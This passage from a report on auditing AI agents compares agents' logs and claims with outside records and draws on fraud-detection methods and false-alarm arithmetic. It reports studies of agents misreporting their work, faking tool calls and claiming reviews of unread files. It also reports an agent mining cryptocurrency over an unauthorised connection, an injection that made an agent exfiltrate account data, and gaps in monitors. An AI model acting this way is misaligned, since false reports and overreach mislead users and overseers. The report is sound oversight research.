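The comparison also relies on an honest operator, who runs the proxy and stores the outside record. A dishonest operator could rewrite both records to agree. The model's provider may hold a third copy of the model calls, which the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the first three GPT-5.5 harnesses, and every one was identical to the proxy's. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls,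 all identical to the proxy's. Where the provider has no copy, the record of model calls can be trusted only if the operator is honest.

Neither check can establish what the user typed. The proxy logs the prompt that the harness sends to the model, but the harness could have added a request the user never made. A separate log from the chat service would show what the user typed.

The experiments were small, covering five harnesses, fourteen programming tasks and runs of at most seven minutes, all under one operator. A customer-service agent that works for days, or passes tasks to other agents, would produce longer records and probably new kinds of harmless mismatch. Its auditors should expect to face the problem of the 37 flagged records again before their list of exemptions is stable.

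### Other outside observers

A company can get an outside record without building a proxy, because much of what an agent does already passes through operating systems, gateways and other services. Each of these handles a different part of the agent's activity.

An operating-system monitor records actions that tool logs can miss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba that opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Checking the tool log against a list of permitted destinations could have flagged the connection if the agent had used a tool that logs destinations, but not if it had opened the connection inside a shell command, for which the log records no destination. The operating-system monitor can record the connection in both cases.

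In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe such a monitor, which they built for Linux. It reads the agent's traffic with the model and logs the programs, files and connections that follow. It links the two by checking which program started which, how soon an action followed the model's reply, and whether names in the reply reappear in the action. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a programming agent to send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server, and the monitor captured the whole sequence. The monitor slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

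Delayed actions are harder to trace. If an agent schedules a script to run in an hour and then stops, the system's scheduler runs the script, so no chain of programs leads back to the agent. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach a label to each file the agent writes, and the label passes to any program that later opens or runs the file. This let them trace a delayed attack back to the model exchange that caused it, with a slowdown of 4.5% to 8%. They have not measured how often the labels link unrelated events or miss real links, so an investigator should treat a label as a lead to check.

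These monitors record what happened on the agent's machine, while a gateway records what left it. Zhao describes an imaginary firm whose mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log passes verification but contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Because the gateway doesn't show who sent the email, these records can't establish whether the agent broke the firm's policy. A gateway that also recorded which program sent each message could settle the question. The need to identify the sender is also a good reason to give every agent its own account.

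For payments, the gateway's log may be the only evidence. *Janus*, a system that logs and controls agents' actions, has a mode in which the agent's own software carries out each step after a check. *Janus* (2026) acknowledges that the software could ignore a refusal and still pay. *Janus*'s log would then show the refusal, and only the payment's own record would show that the money had moved. Finding this contradiction, the "denied yet executed" case from the refund example, requires both records.

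Services could also provide proof of what they received. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt with the service's own key and publish it in encrypted form, so that only the agent's owner can read it. A compromised agent can't forge these receipts. But an action that involves no service produces no receipt, a service could conspire with the operator, and Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

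*Agent Authenticator* (2026) places the observer one step earlier, at a separate component that must sign every call for which an agent needs credentials. The component logs each call as it signs or refuses it. File edits and other local actions need no signature, so the harness writes their entries, which are labeled as coming from it. Such labels let an investigator see which entries in any combined log an outside writer can confirm.

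| Outside observer | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy for model traffic | Requests to the model and its replies | Whether tool outputs were true |
| Model provider's copy | The same, beyond the operator's control | Calls it did not store, and everything outside the model traffic |
| Operating-system monitor | Programs, files and connections | Effects on other machines, and sometimes delayed actions |
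| Mail or payment gateway | Messages and payments that pass through it | Who used a shared account, and other routes |
| Receipts from services | Calls that each service received | Local actions, and services that issue no receipts |
| Credential signer | Calls that need credentials | Local actions |

The shop in the refund example already has two of the outside records it needs, because the policy service and the payment gateway each keep their own logs, but it has no way to match them. If the harness passes the same call identifier to both, the shop can compare three lists each day: refunds the harness logged, refunds the policy service approved and refunds the gateway paid. Any refund that isn't on all three lists needs an explanation.

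## Checking what an agent says it did against what it did

Matching those three lists shows what happened to each refund, but none of them records what the agent told the customer. In the refund example, the agent said there would be no refund, but the gateway paid $480. Users often see only the agent's final report, so a false one can mislead them about their money, files or software. The report is also harder to check than identifiers and amounts because it is ordinary prose.

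### Matching claims to evidence

The check has four steps:

1. Split the report into claims. Keep each statement about what the agent did ("I ran the tests") or changed ("your booking now includes breakfast"), and leave out advice and opinions.
2. Decide what evidence each claim needs. If the agent says it read a file, some tool output must contain text from that file. If it says it changed a booking, the booking system must show the change.
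3. Search for that evidence. Include the tool calls of any subagents, which are helper agents that take on parts of the task.
4. Label each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

A missing tool call contradicts an agent's claim that it took an action only if the log is complete. If calls may be missing from the log, as they were from SWE-agent's records, a reviewer can't tell from it whether the claim is true.

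Suppose the shop asks an agent to review the 12 files of its refund program and fix any faults. According to the log, the agent listed the folder, opened eight files in full and searched the folder for the word "limit", which returned two lines from a ninth file. It then ran the tests, which all passed, and edited one file afterwards. The table compares four claims from the agent's report with the log.

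| Claim | Evidence in the log | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all 12 files" | Text from nine files, and only the names of the other three | Contradicted |
| "I ran the tests" | A test command and its output | Supported |
| "All tests pass with my fix" | The tests passed before the edit and did not run again | Undecidable |
| "I read the code carefully" | Nothing that could show this | Undecidable |

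A small change in a claim's wording can change its label. The third claim is undecidable because the tests might pass with the fix, but the record would contradict "I tested my fix". If the agent had claimed to review nine files, the label would depend on whether seeing two lines of a file counts as reviewing it. The checker should settle such questions before looking at any reports.

### Claimed reviews of unread files

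*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) applied this kind of check to twelve models. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service with 100 files or planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. The files for each task fit together in every proprietary model's context window, and the prompts asked the agents to explain the scope of their review.

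The researchers measured coverage from tool calls alone. For each file, a program listed the lines that appeared in no other file. It counted the file as "touched" if at least one of those lines appeared in the tool output that the agent or a subagent received. That output could come from a read, search or bulk command, but the file's name alone was not enough. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the lists of touched and untouched files, without seeing the rest of the run.

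| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Agent missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Agent missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading, meaning they either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Only the false claims are contradictions. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Checking claims one by one would miss most of that model's misleading reports, so an auditor should also list the files the task covers and check that the report accounts for each one.

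Counting a file as touched after a single line is a very lenient test, so the contradictions it finds are hard to dispute. An agent that claims to have read an untouched file can't have skimmed it, because none of the file's distinctive text reached the agent. A stricter test would find more gaps, since agents read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of runs, and read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file. But an agent may have good reasons to search a file instead of reading it in full, so those gaps would be weaker evidence of a false report.

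The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to use subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. It also cut false claims of a complete review from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Better coverage therefore reduced false claims without making the agents more open about what they had missed.

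Tool calls can't show how well an agent understood what it read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty mathematical proof, in some runs the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in a corrected form. In those runs it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. A log of tool calls would support the claim that the agent read the file, but an auditor would have to read the proof to find the false statement in the report.

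The rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They made the tasks large because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. The 67.9% figure therefore applies to long, demanding reviews and may not hold for shorter tasks.

### Unfinished tasks reported as complete

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what he calls "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the system shows that it hasn't. His data include 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A run fails if the system doesn't end in the state the task requires.

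| Type of service | Failed runs | False success, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |

Across all three services, Advani counted 616 false successes, or about 6% of all runs. He identified them by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been processed". People who labelled a sample of 200 failures by hand agreed with the search in 91.5% of cases.

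In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. An agent might make fewer false claims when a second party can check them, and Advani considers such checking a promising defence. But he treats the explanation as a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from one type of service with 15 false successes, and its tasks differ in other ways too.

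Advani also analysed runs from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, and found false success in 75.8% of the failures in which the agent had recorded a verdict on its own work. The runs used 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

### Asking another model to judge

Many companies use a second model to read an agent's run and decide whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several prompts and measured them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

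The highest score any judge reached was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The judges seemed to rely on confident wording, since they rated runs with words such as "successfully" as more complete whether or not the task had succeeded. They were also more likely to mark a run as failed if the agent admitted failure than if it falsely claimed success.

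A simple text classifier, which scores a run by the words and word pairs it contains, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. When Advani set it to flag 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of its flags were false alarms. Its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when he trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. When he rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both classifiers and judges changed in about 20–25% of cases.

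The classifier detects anomalies, not contradictions, because it never compares a claim with the evidence. Its flags can help a reviewer choose which reports to check first.

The judges in Advani's test were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on synthetic agent runs with planted faults. In one type of fault, the agent reports an email as sent after the email tool returned an error. Several models scored above 80 out of 100 at separating risky runs from safe ones, but none reached 37 when they also had to find the faulty step and identify the exact type of fault. Checking claims requires this harder skill, because the checker must find the specific entry that contradicts the claim.

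Models do better with narrower questions. In OverclaimBench, a program found the untouched files and the model only had to judge what the report said about them. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea also kept the questions narrow in a joint test of three agents, giving an automated judge yes-or-no criteria such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email" (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The judge read the contents of the email tool call, not the agent's description of the email. The institutes still found mismatches between claims and actions, and cases where the judge interpreted a criterion differently from people. A company could use a model to extract the claims, a program to search for the evidence and a person to review the contradictions.

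### Why the final state is stronger evidence than the transcript

A transcript of the conversation, the tool calls and their results can look convincing even if the agent has not done what the user asked. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty, which the guest discovers at check-in.

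ThinkingBox is a test environment with 507 simulated business tasks. After each run, it compares the final contents of the database with the contents the task requires. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) analysed 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 80.88% of them, the agent called a tool that changes data at least once and ended the conversation normally. In 67.24% of the failed runs, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. Someone who checked only for these signs would have accepted those runs as successes.

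In one failed run, an employee asked for permission to edit data in an administration tool. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access. The agent then told the employee, "I've updated your access accordingly". The transcript alone shows this contradiction because it contains both the error and the claim.

Other failures are visible only in the database. A tool may correctly report success after changing the wrong customer's record. Li and colleagues found unwanted extra changes in 43.30% of the failed runs, and an agent's report may omit such changes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) also compares the state of the system before and after a run, across 224 scheduling, messaging, file and project management tasks. Before either project, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) graded customer-service agents by the final state of a database.

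Transcripts can also be false. The altered test results in the previous section reached both the model and the harness's record, so a claim based on them would match the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A faked refund call would not change the customer's account balance, even if the transcript showed one.

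The ThinkingBox figures count failed tasks, not false reports. An agent can end a conversation normally without claiming success. Also, 477 of the 507 tasks don't check the final message, so a run that makes the right change and then misreports it would pass them. Catching the false message in the refund example requires comparing the message with the gateway's log.

The final state is also harder to interpret outside a test. Microsoft's method works because the test controls both the starting data and every way it can change. In a real hotel, a receptionist might delete the room request after the agent adds it. The hotel's software should therefore save the booking before and after each of the agent's calls, or keep a log of changes with the call identifiers. Some actions, such as reading a file, leave no trace in the final state, so claims about a file review still have to be checked against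 tool output or an operating-system monitor.

### False reports in everyday use

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. A model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. For example, some agents said that tests or uploads had succeeded, but the developer's next message showed that they had failed.

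This figure is a share of the developers' complaints, not of sessions, and it includes only false reports that a developer noticed and challenged in the conversation. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work overall. The data also come from developers who made their logs public, and those developers may not be typical.

The number of episodes per message fell over time, but false reports made up a growing share of them. Part of that growth may come from a shift toward command-line sessions later in the study, since false reports made up 26.66% of episodes there, compared with 20.36% in code editors. The growth was not statistically significant within command-line sessions or code editors alone.

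AI developers also describe this behaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and known problems. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Anthropic model to leave flawed code unreported. Its later card for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic also acknowledges in that card that Opus 5 may pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. A checker should therefore trace such claims to the subagent's own tool calls. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the problems it found in coding work.

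### Error, overstatement and deception

Suppose an agent tells a customer "I have refunded your payment", but the payment gateway has no record of a refund. Different causes could produce this same contradiction. The agent may have misread an unclear reply from the gateway as a success. It may have overstated what it knew by reporting success without checking the reply. Or it may have recognized that the refund had failed and reported success so that the customer would stop asking.

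Smyth and colleagues therefore define overclaiming without reference to intent. They suggest two ways training could produce it, neither of which requires the model to plan to deceive anyone. If graders reward convincing reports without checking the work, a model may learn that claiming completion is enough. Alternatively, if the training tasks were so easy that the model always finished them, its training would not have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done.

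OpenAI said an earlier model, o3, made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading.

A model's written reasoning sometimes suggests why it made a false claim. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success among the models in Advani's customer-service data, at 79% of its failures. Its reasoning often included arguments that an action should have worked, without a check of whether it had. This looks more like overstatement than deception, although the reasoning is also model output and may not show why the model made the claim. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48.17% of the false reports in their coding sessions.

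A company can correct the customer's record without knowing the cause, but the cause affects what it should change. Clearer error messages would help if the agent misreads replies, and requiring it to check the gateway before each report would help if it overstates what it did. Showing that the agent intended to deceive requires evidence beyond the contradiction.

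## Impossible records in fraud detection and the problem of false alarms

A false report from an agent resembles a false invoice, since both describe work that nobody did and a second record may show this. Auditors and insurers were comparing invoices, payments and claims with other records long before agents existed, and they have examined far more cases than any study of agents. They can find many impossible records with little effort, but when false records are rare, even a check that is almost always right can produce mostly false alarms.

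### Four standard checks

Three-way matching compares an order, a delivery note and an invoice. Suppose the shop in the refund example orders 100 shirts at $12 each and receives 80, but the supplier invoices it for all 100. The invoice is for $1,200 and the delivered shirts cost $960, so the payment system holds the invoice until someone explains the $240 difference. The buyer, the warehouse and the supplier each write one of the documents, so none of them alone can make all three agree.

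Companies usually accept small differences between an invoice and its order, such as a delivery charge that was not on the order. In BPM Conference's *Audit analytics with a process view* (2021), Angelique Koopman says her team's analyses account for the thresholds in a company's matching system. An auditor who ignored them would flag invoices that the company had knowingly accepted.

A duplicate payment check looks for two payments with the same supplier, invoice number and amount. It has to allow for typing differences, such as "INV-104" and "INV104". Matching only the supplier and amount would also flag legitimate repeat payments, such as monthly rent.

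Checks for overlapping services flag records that put one person in two places at once, such as a nurse's bills for home visits at two addresses between 10:00 and 11:00. The impossible travel check applies the same idea to logins. If an account logs in from London at 09:00 and from Sydney at 10:00, its owner would have had to travel about 17,000 km in an hour, a trip that takes an airliner about 19 hours. A common harmless cause of such logins is a virtual private network, which makes users appear to be wherever its server is.

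Checks for overlapping services and impossible travel assume that each account belongs to one person. An agent can fail them without doing anything wrong, because a company can run several copies of it at once on servers in different countries. Three-way matching and duplicate checks work better for agents because they track goods and money. If the gateway pays a refund twice, the shop loses the money twice, however many copies of the agent were running.

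### A mean that no set of answers can produce

Some figures are impossible on their own, without a second record. Suppose an agent summarises a survey and reports that 28 customers gave the shop a mean score of 5.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. Every answer is a whole number, so their total is also a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. Rounded to two decimal places, they give

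145 / 28 = 5.18 and 146 / 28 = 5.21

No set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean of 5.19, so either the mean or the number of answers is wrong.

Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced this check in *The GRIM Test* (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"). They applied it to 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals, but only 71 reported figures that the test could check. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets. They confirmed at least one reporting error in all nine cases, and three articles needed extensive corrections.

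The data confirmed that the test finds real errors, but an error doesn't prove fraud. An author may have mistyped a number or counted participants who skipped the question.

The test also requires knowing how many answers were averaged. If each of the 28 customers answered three questions and the agent averaged all 84 answers, a total of 436 gives 5.19, and the report is consistent. The test is useless with 100 or more answers, because every mean with two decimal places is possible. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 pairs of decimals can occur, so the test would catch about 72% of means with randomly invented decimals.

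### Doctors who billed for more hours than a week contains

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays doctors according to codes for the services they provide. Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, used these codes to estimate how long each doctor must have worked:

1. They assigned a number of minutes to each code. Some codes come with a typical time, such as 30 minutes for one kind of first visit and 60 minutes for the most complex kind. For other codes, they estimated the time from Medicare's own measure of the work involved.
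2. When they had several estimates for a code, they used the shortest.
3. They multiplied the minutes by the number of times the doctor billed the code in a year, and added up the results for all codes.
4. They divided the total by 51 working weeks.

They applied the method to 623,959 doctors and other individual practitioners. In 2012, the claims of 2,292 of them implied more than 100 hours of work a week, and the claims of 615 implied at least 168 hours, the total number in a week. The figures for 2013 were 2,120 and 530.

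These estimates were conservative because the data left out services that a doctor billed fewer than ten times in a year and covered only one part of Medicare, which accounts for less than 31% of an average doctor's services. For comparison, the most time that any doctor in a national survey spent on Medicare patients was 50 hours a week, according to the Fang and Gong (2016) working paper.

Exceeding the 100-hour threshold is an anomaly, since a few people might work that much. Exceeding 168 hours, the length of a week, would be a contradiction, but only if the minutes and the number of services are right. In 2020, Matsumoto, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, disputed both figures in a comment published under the same title.

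The "service count" field caused the worst problem. For eye operations such as cataract surgery, one doctor often operates and another provides the follow-up care. Some doctors who provided only follow-up care entered the number of days as the service count, so 90 days of follow-up, worth about 1.7 units on Medicare's scale of work, looked like 90 operations, worth 766.8 units. Other services took less time than the data implied because several doctors shared one operation, or because one doctor performed two procedures together and prepared the patient only once.

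The service times were also unreliable. They came from a table of existing estimates based on surveys of doctors, who have a financial reason to report longer times. Fang and Gong thought some of the times came from a study in which researchers measured services on site, but that study had not yet produced any data. They also made programming errors.

Matsumoto recalculated the hours from detailed claims for a random 5% of Medicare patients and scaled them up. The table compares the number of doctors above each threshold in 2013.

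| Estimate | 100 hours a week | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and Gong, original | 2,120 | 530 |
| Fang and Gong, with corrected times | 1,683 | 450 |
| Matsumoto, before corrections | 2,614 | 748 |
| Matsumoto, with corrected times and service counts | 975 | 150 |

Matsumoto's corrections removed 63% of the doctors above 100 hours a week and 80% of those above 168. His starting figures are higher than the original ones partly because scaling up a small sample adds noise, which pushes some doctors over the threshold by chance.

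In their reply, Fang and Gong (2020) accepted the errors in their data and code. They also acknowledged that the data overcounted services, but argued that Matsumoto's estimate of the effect was noisy and biased. In the appendix, they report that correcting the times reduced the number of flagged doctors by about 20% and left the main patterns unchanged. For example, flagged doctors still tended to work in smaller practices. They add that measuring the amount of overbilling was never a key aim.

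Their corrected figures still use the original service counts, so the 450 doctors above 168 hours did not necessarily bill for impossible work. Matsumoto looked at 199 doctors whom the original method flagged but his sample did not, and who had billed for one of three eye procedures. They averaged 2,738 services in the data but 70 patients. When he counted one service per patient per day, only five of the 199 remained above 100 hours. Such miscounting may also help explain why optometrists, who often provide follow-up care after eye surgery, made up 31% of the doctors flagged for 2012 in the reply but less than 3% of the comparison group.

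Neither side established which of the flagged doctors had overbilled. The method can still help a regulator decide whose detailed claims to read first, if someone has checked what each field counts. An agent's record can cause the same mistake if one tool's "count" field is the number of completed refunds and another's is the number of attempts.

### Checking every purchase against the prescribed process

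Process mining checks whole sequences of actions. A program reconstructs the steps each purchase went through from a company's event log, and auditors compare them with the prescribed steps. In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) applied this method to purchasing data from a large global bank. They found payments without approval, breaches of the bank's own procedures, and cases where one person had carried out steps that the rules assign to different people. The bank's internal auditors had missed these cases when they examined the same data by conventional methods.

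Fluxicon, which sells process-mining software, published an example that shows how few deviations may matter. Auditors for the City of Vienna examined all 2,550 purchases that one organisation made in 2019, and Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023) reports three results:

| Rule | Deviations | The auditors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The order comes before the invoice | 7% of purchases | Some employees had bought things without prior authorization |
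| Someone releases each order | 17% of invoiced orders | Tolerable, because all were for office supplies, which need no release |
| Two people approve any order above €20,000 | One order | A breach, although the records documented a release in two stages |

The largest group of deviations involved office supplies and was harmless. The smallest group broke a rule that protects the largest payments, so an auditor who ranked the rules by number of deviations would have checked that rule last.

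The 7% of purchases that began with an invoice did not have contradictory records. The entries may all have been true, since an employee can buy something first and create the order later. These purchases resemble a refund that an agent issues before anyone approves it.

Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi argue in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining* that event logs are valuable to auditors mainly because a system records them automatically and independently of the person under audit. For example, a purchasing clerk doesn't write the purchasing system's log. An agent's log has the same independence only if something other than the agent records it.

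### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, 10 of which are misconduct, and a check catches six of the 10 but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless actions. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms and six real ones, so only about 0.6% of its alarms would be real.

In general, if π is the base rate, d is the share of misconduct that the check catches and f is the false alarm rate, then

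share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table shows the result for different false alarm rates when the check catches six of the 10 cases.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 6 | 38% |
| One in a million | 1 | 6 | 86% |

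Catching more misconduct barely changes these shares. If the check with a false alarm rate of 0.1% caught all 10 cases, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 0.6% to 1%.

People often overlook the base rate and assume that an alarm from an accurate check is probably real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how much this mistake matters in computer security, using a hypothetical small office network that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, including 10 from each of two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions, the share would be 58%. If it caught every intrusion but flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, the share would be about 2%.

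Axelsson also considered how many false alarms a person can tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. In the agent example, only the check with a false alarm rate of one in a million would keep an operator's trust by that standard.

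Showing that a check is this reliable takes a lot of data. If it flags none of three million harmless actions, an auditor can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below about one in a million. The reconciliation experiments produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, but that is far too few to establish such a low rate.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per run. If a check flags each harmless action independently with a probability of 0.1%, about 18% of harmless runs with 200 actions will contain at least one alarm. A supplier could accurately advertise a false alarm rate of 0.1% while its customers reviewed nearly a fifth of such runs.

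### When strict rules beat statistical scores

A statistical score ranks actions by how unusual they are, and some harmless actions are always unusual. If a security team flags the highest 0.1% of scores, it gets 1,000 alarms per million actions even when there is no misconduct. A strict rule can avoid false alarms entirely. For example, if each grant works only once and the log is accurate, no harmless action will appear as a second use of a grant.

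False alarms from a strict rule come from faulty records or false assumptions, which engineers can often correct. In the Vienna audit, exempting office supplies would have removed every false alarm about missing releases. A better clock or a unique identifier can similarly remove false alarms from rules about agents. Raising the threshold of a statistical score is normally a worse fix, because it removes false alarms but also misses more misconduct.

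Strict rules lose this advantage when faults in the records are more common than misconduct. If a logging fault makes one in 10,000 harmless actions appear to break a rule, a million actions produce 100 false alarms, and the six real alarms are again only 6% of the total. A false assumption can also affect the same people repeatedly, as it did with the doctors who provided follow-up eye care. Calling a record "impossible" may then make an accusation more convincing than the evidence justifies. The British Post Office prosecuted innocent branch managers over losses that existed only in its faulty Horizon software.

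A strict rule also misses any misconduct that leaves a consistent record, such as a series of refunds just below the $500 limit. Axelsson notes that anomaly detectors can in principle find new kinds of attack and abuses of legitimate access that are hard to describe in a policy. However, if a detector learns from behaviour, an attacker may be able to train it to accept misconduct as normal. As early as 1988, researchers were proposing to combine anomaly detection with predefined rules.

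Requiring two checks to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If each check catches 60% of misconduct and flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, both will flag only one harmless action in a million. Together they will catch 36% of misconduct, or between three and four of the 10 cases, and about 78% of the joint alarms will be real. But errors often have a common cause. If the policy service's log is missing an approval, a rule about approvals and a score for unusual payments may both flag the same honest refund.

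### Ranking, grouping and sampling alarms

Jans and Hosseinpour (2019) warn in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* that large numbers of false alarms can incapacitate an internal audit department. They propose active learning, in which a program selects cases for an auditor to judge and uses the answers to classify other cases.

Investigators can also rank alarms by how much money each minute of review is likely to save. Suppose one alarm concerns a $480 refund and has a 50% chance of being real, while another concerns a $20,000 transfer and has a 5% chance. The expected losses are $240 and $1,000. If the refund takes 10 minutes to review and the transfer takes two hours, the refund should come first, because reviewing it covers $24 of expected loss per minute, compared with about $8 for the transfer. An irreversible payment may still deserve priority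 if the team can stop it in time.

Grouping alarms by cause can save more time than ranking them. If 300 alarms began the day the shop updated its harness and all come from records missing the same field, an engineer can investigate them as one fault. Investigators also group alarms by person. In *Process Mining of Event Logs*, Chiu and Jans analyze whether the same employees appear in several potential breaches. For agents, it can also help to group alarms by model, harness version, user or tool. Although a single failed check may be an accident, an agent whose runs fail five different checks deserves a closer look.

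*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that responding to every alarm costs too much when few users are hackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies", which use the timing of alarms to decide when to respond. Waiting suits alarms about slow or reversible actions better than alarms about a large payment in progress.

After a program has checked every case, people can examine a sample closely. The Vienna auditors did this, and Fluxicon reports that they sampled from the cases with irregularities. Reviewing a random sample from each group of alarms can show whether the group is mostly harmless. The team should still keep the alarms it hasn't reviewed, since a mostly harmless group may contain a few real cases.

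Reviewing only alarms can't show how much misconduct the checks miss. Random samples of unflagged actions help only when misconduct is common. In the earlier example, the check missed four cases among almost a million unflagged actions, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 0.4% chance of including one. A team can instead plant false records and count how many the checks find, but the result applies only to the kinds of misconduct the team thought to plant.

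### How offenders adapt to known rules

People who know a threshold can stay below it. If two people must approve any order above €20,000, an employee might split a €22,000 purchase into two orders of €11,000. Auditors respond by adding up related orders over a period, as a quantity rule does for refunds. Employees can also exploit exemptions, because once auditors stop looking at unreleased orders for office supplies, an employee has a reason to describe other purchases as office supplies.

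An offender can also try to make the records agree. To get a false invoice through three-way matching, a supplier needs a matching order and delivery note, which normally means finding help inside the company or breaking into its systems. The extra people and records give investigators more chances to discover the fraud. Such a rule can therefore remain useful after everyone knows about it, as long as the offender doesn't control all the records.

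False alarms can also help offenders. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an ordinary alarm during a building's normal hours, when staff are used to false alarms and respond less carefully. A check on agent records that often raises false alarms can help a real attacker in the same way, because reviewers become less careful with its alerts. Reducing false alarms therefore improves security as well as saving time.

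Companies can make checks harder to predict by keeping exact thresholds private and reviewing some transactions at random. But honest employees and suppliers need to know which rules to follow, so a company can publish the rule that large purchases need two approvals without revealing which smaller purchases it reviews.

### Payments that nobody can link to a task

Every check described so far assumes that an investigator can tell which records belong together. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, *Fortune*, August 2026) describes a dispute in which this is impossible. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway, and the user challenges the charge.

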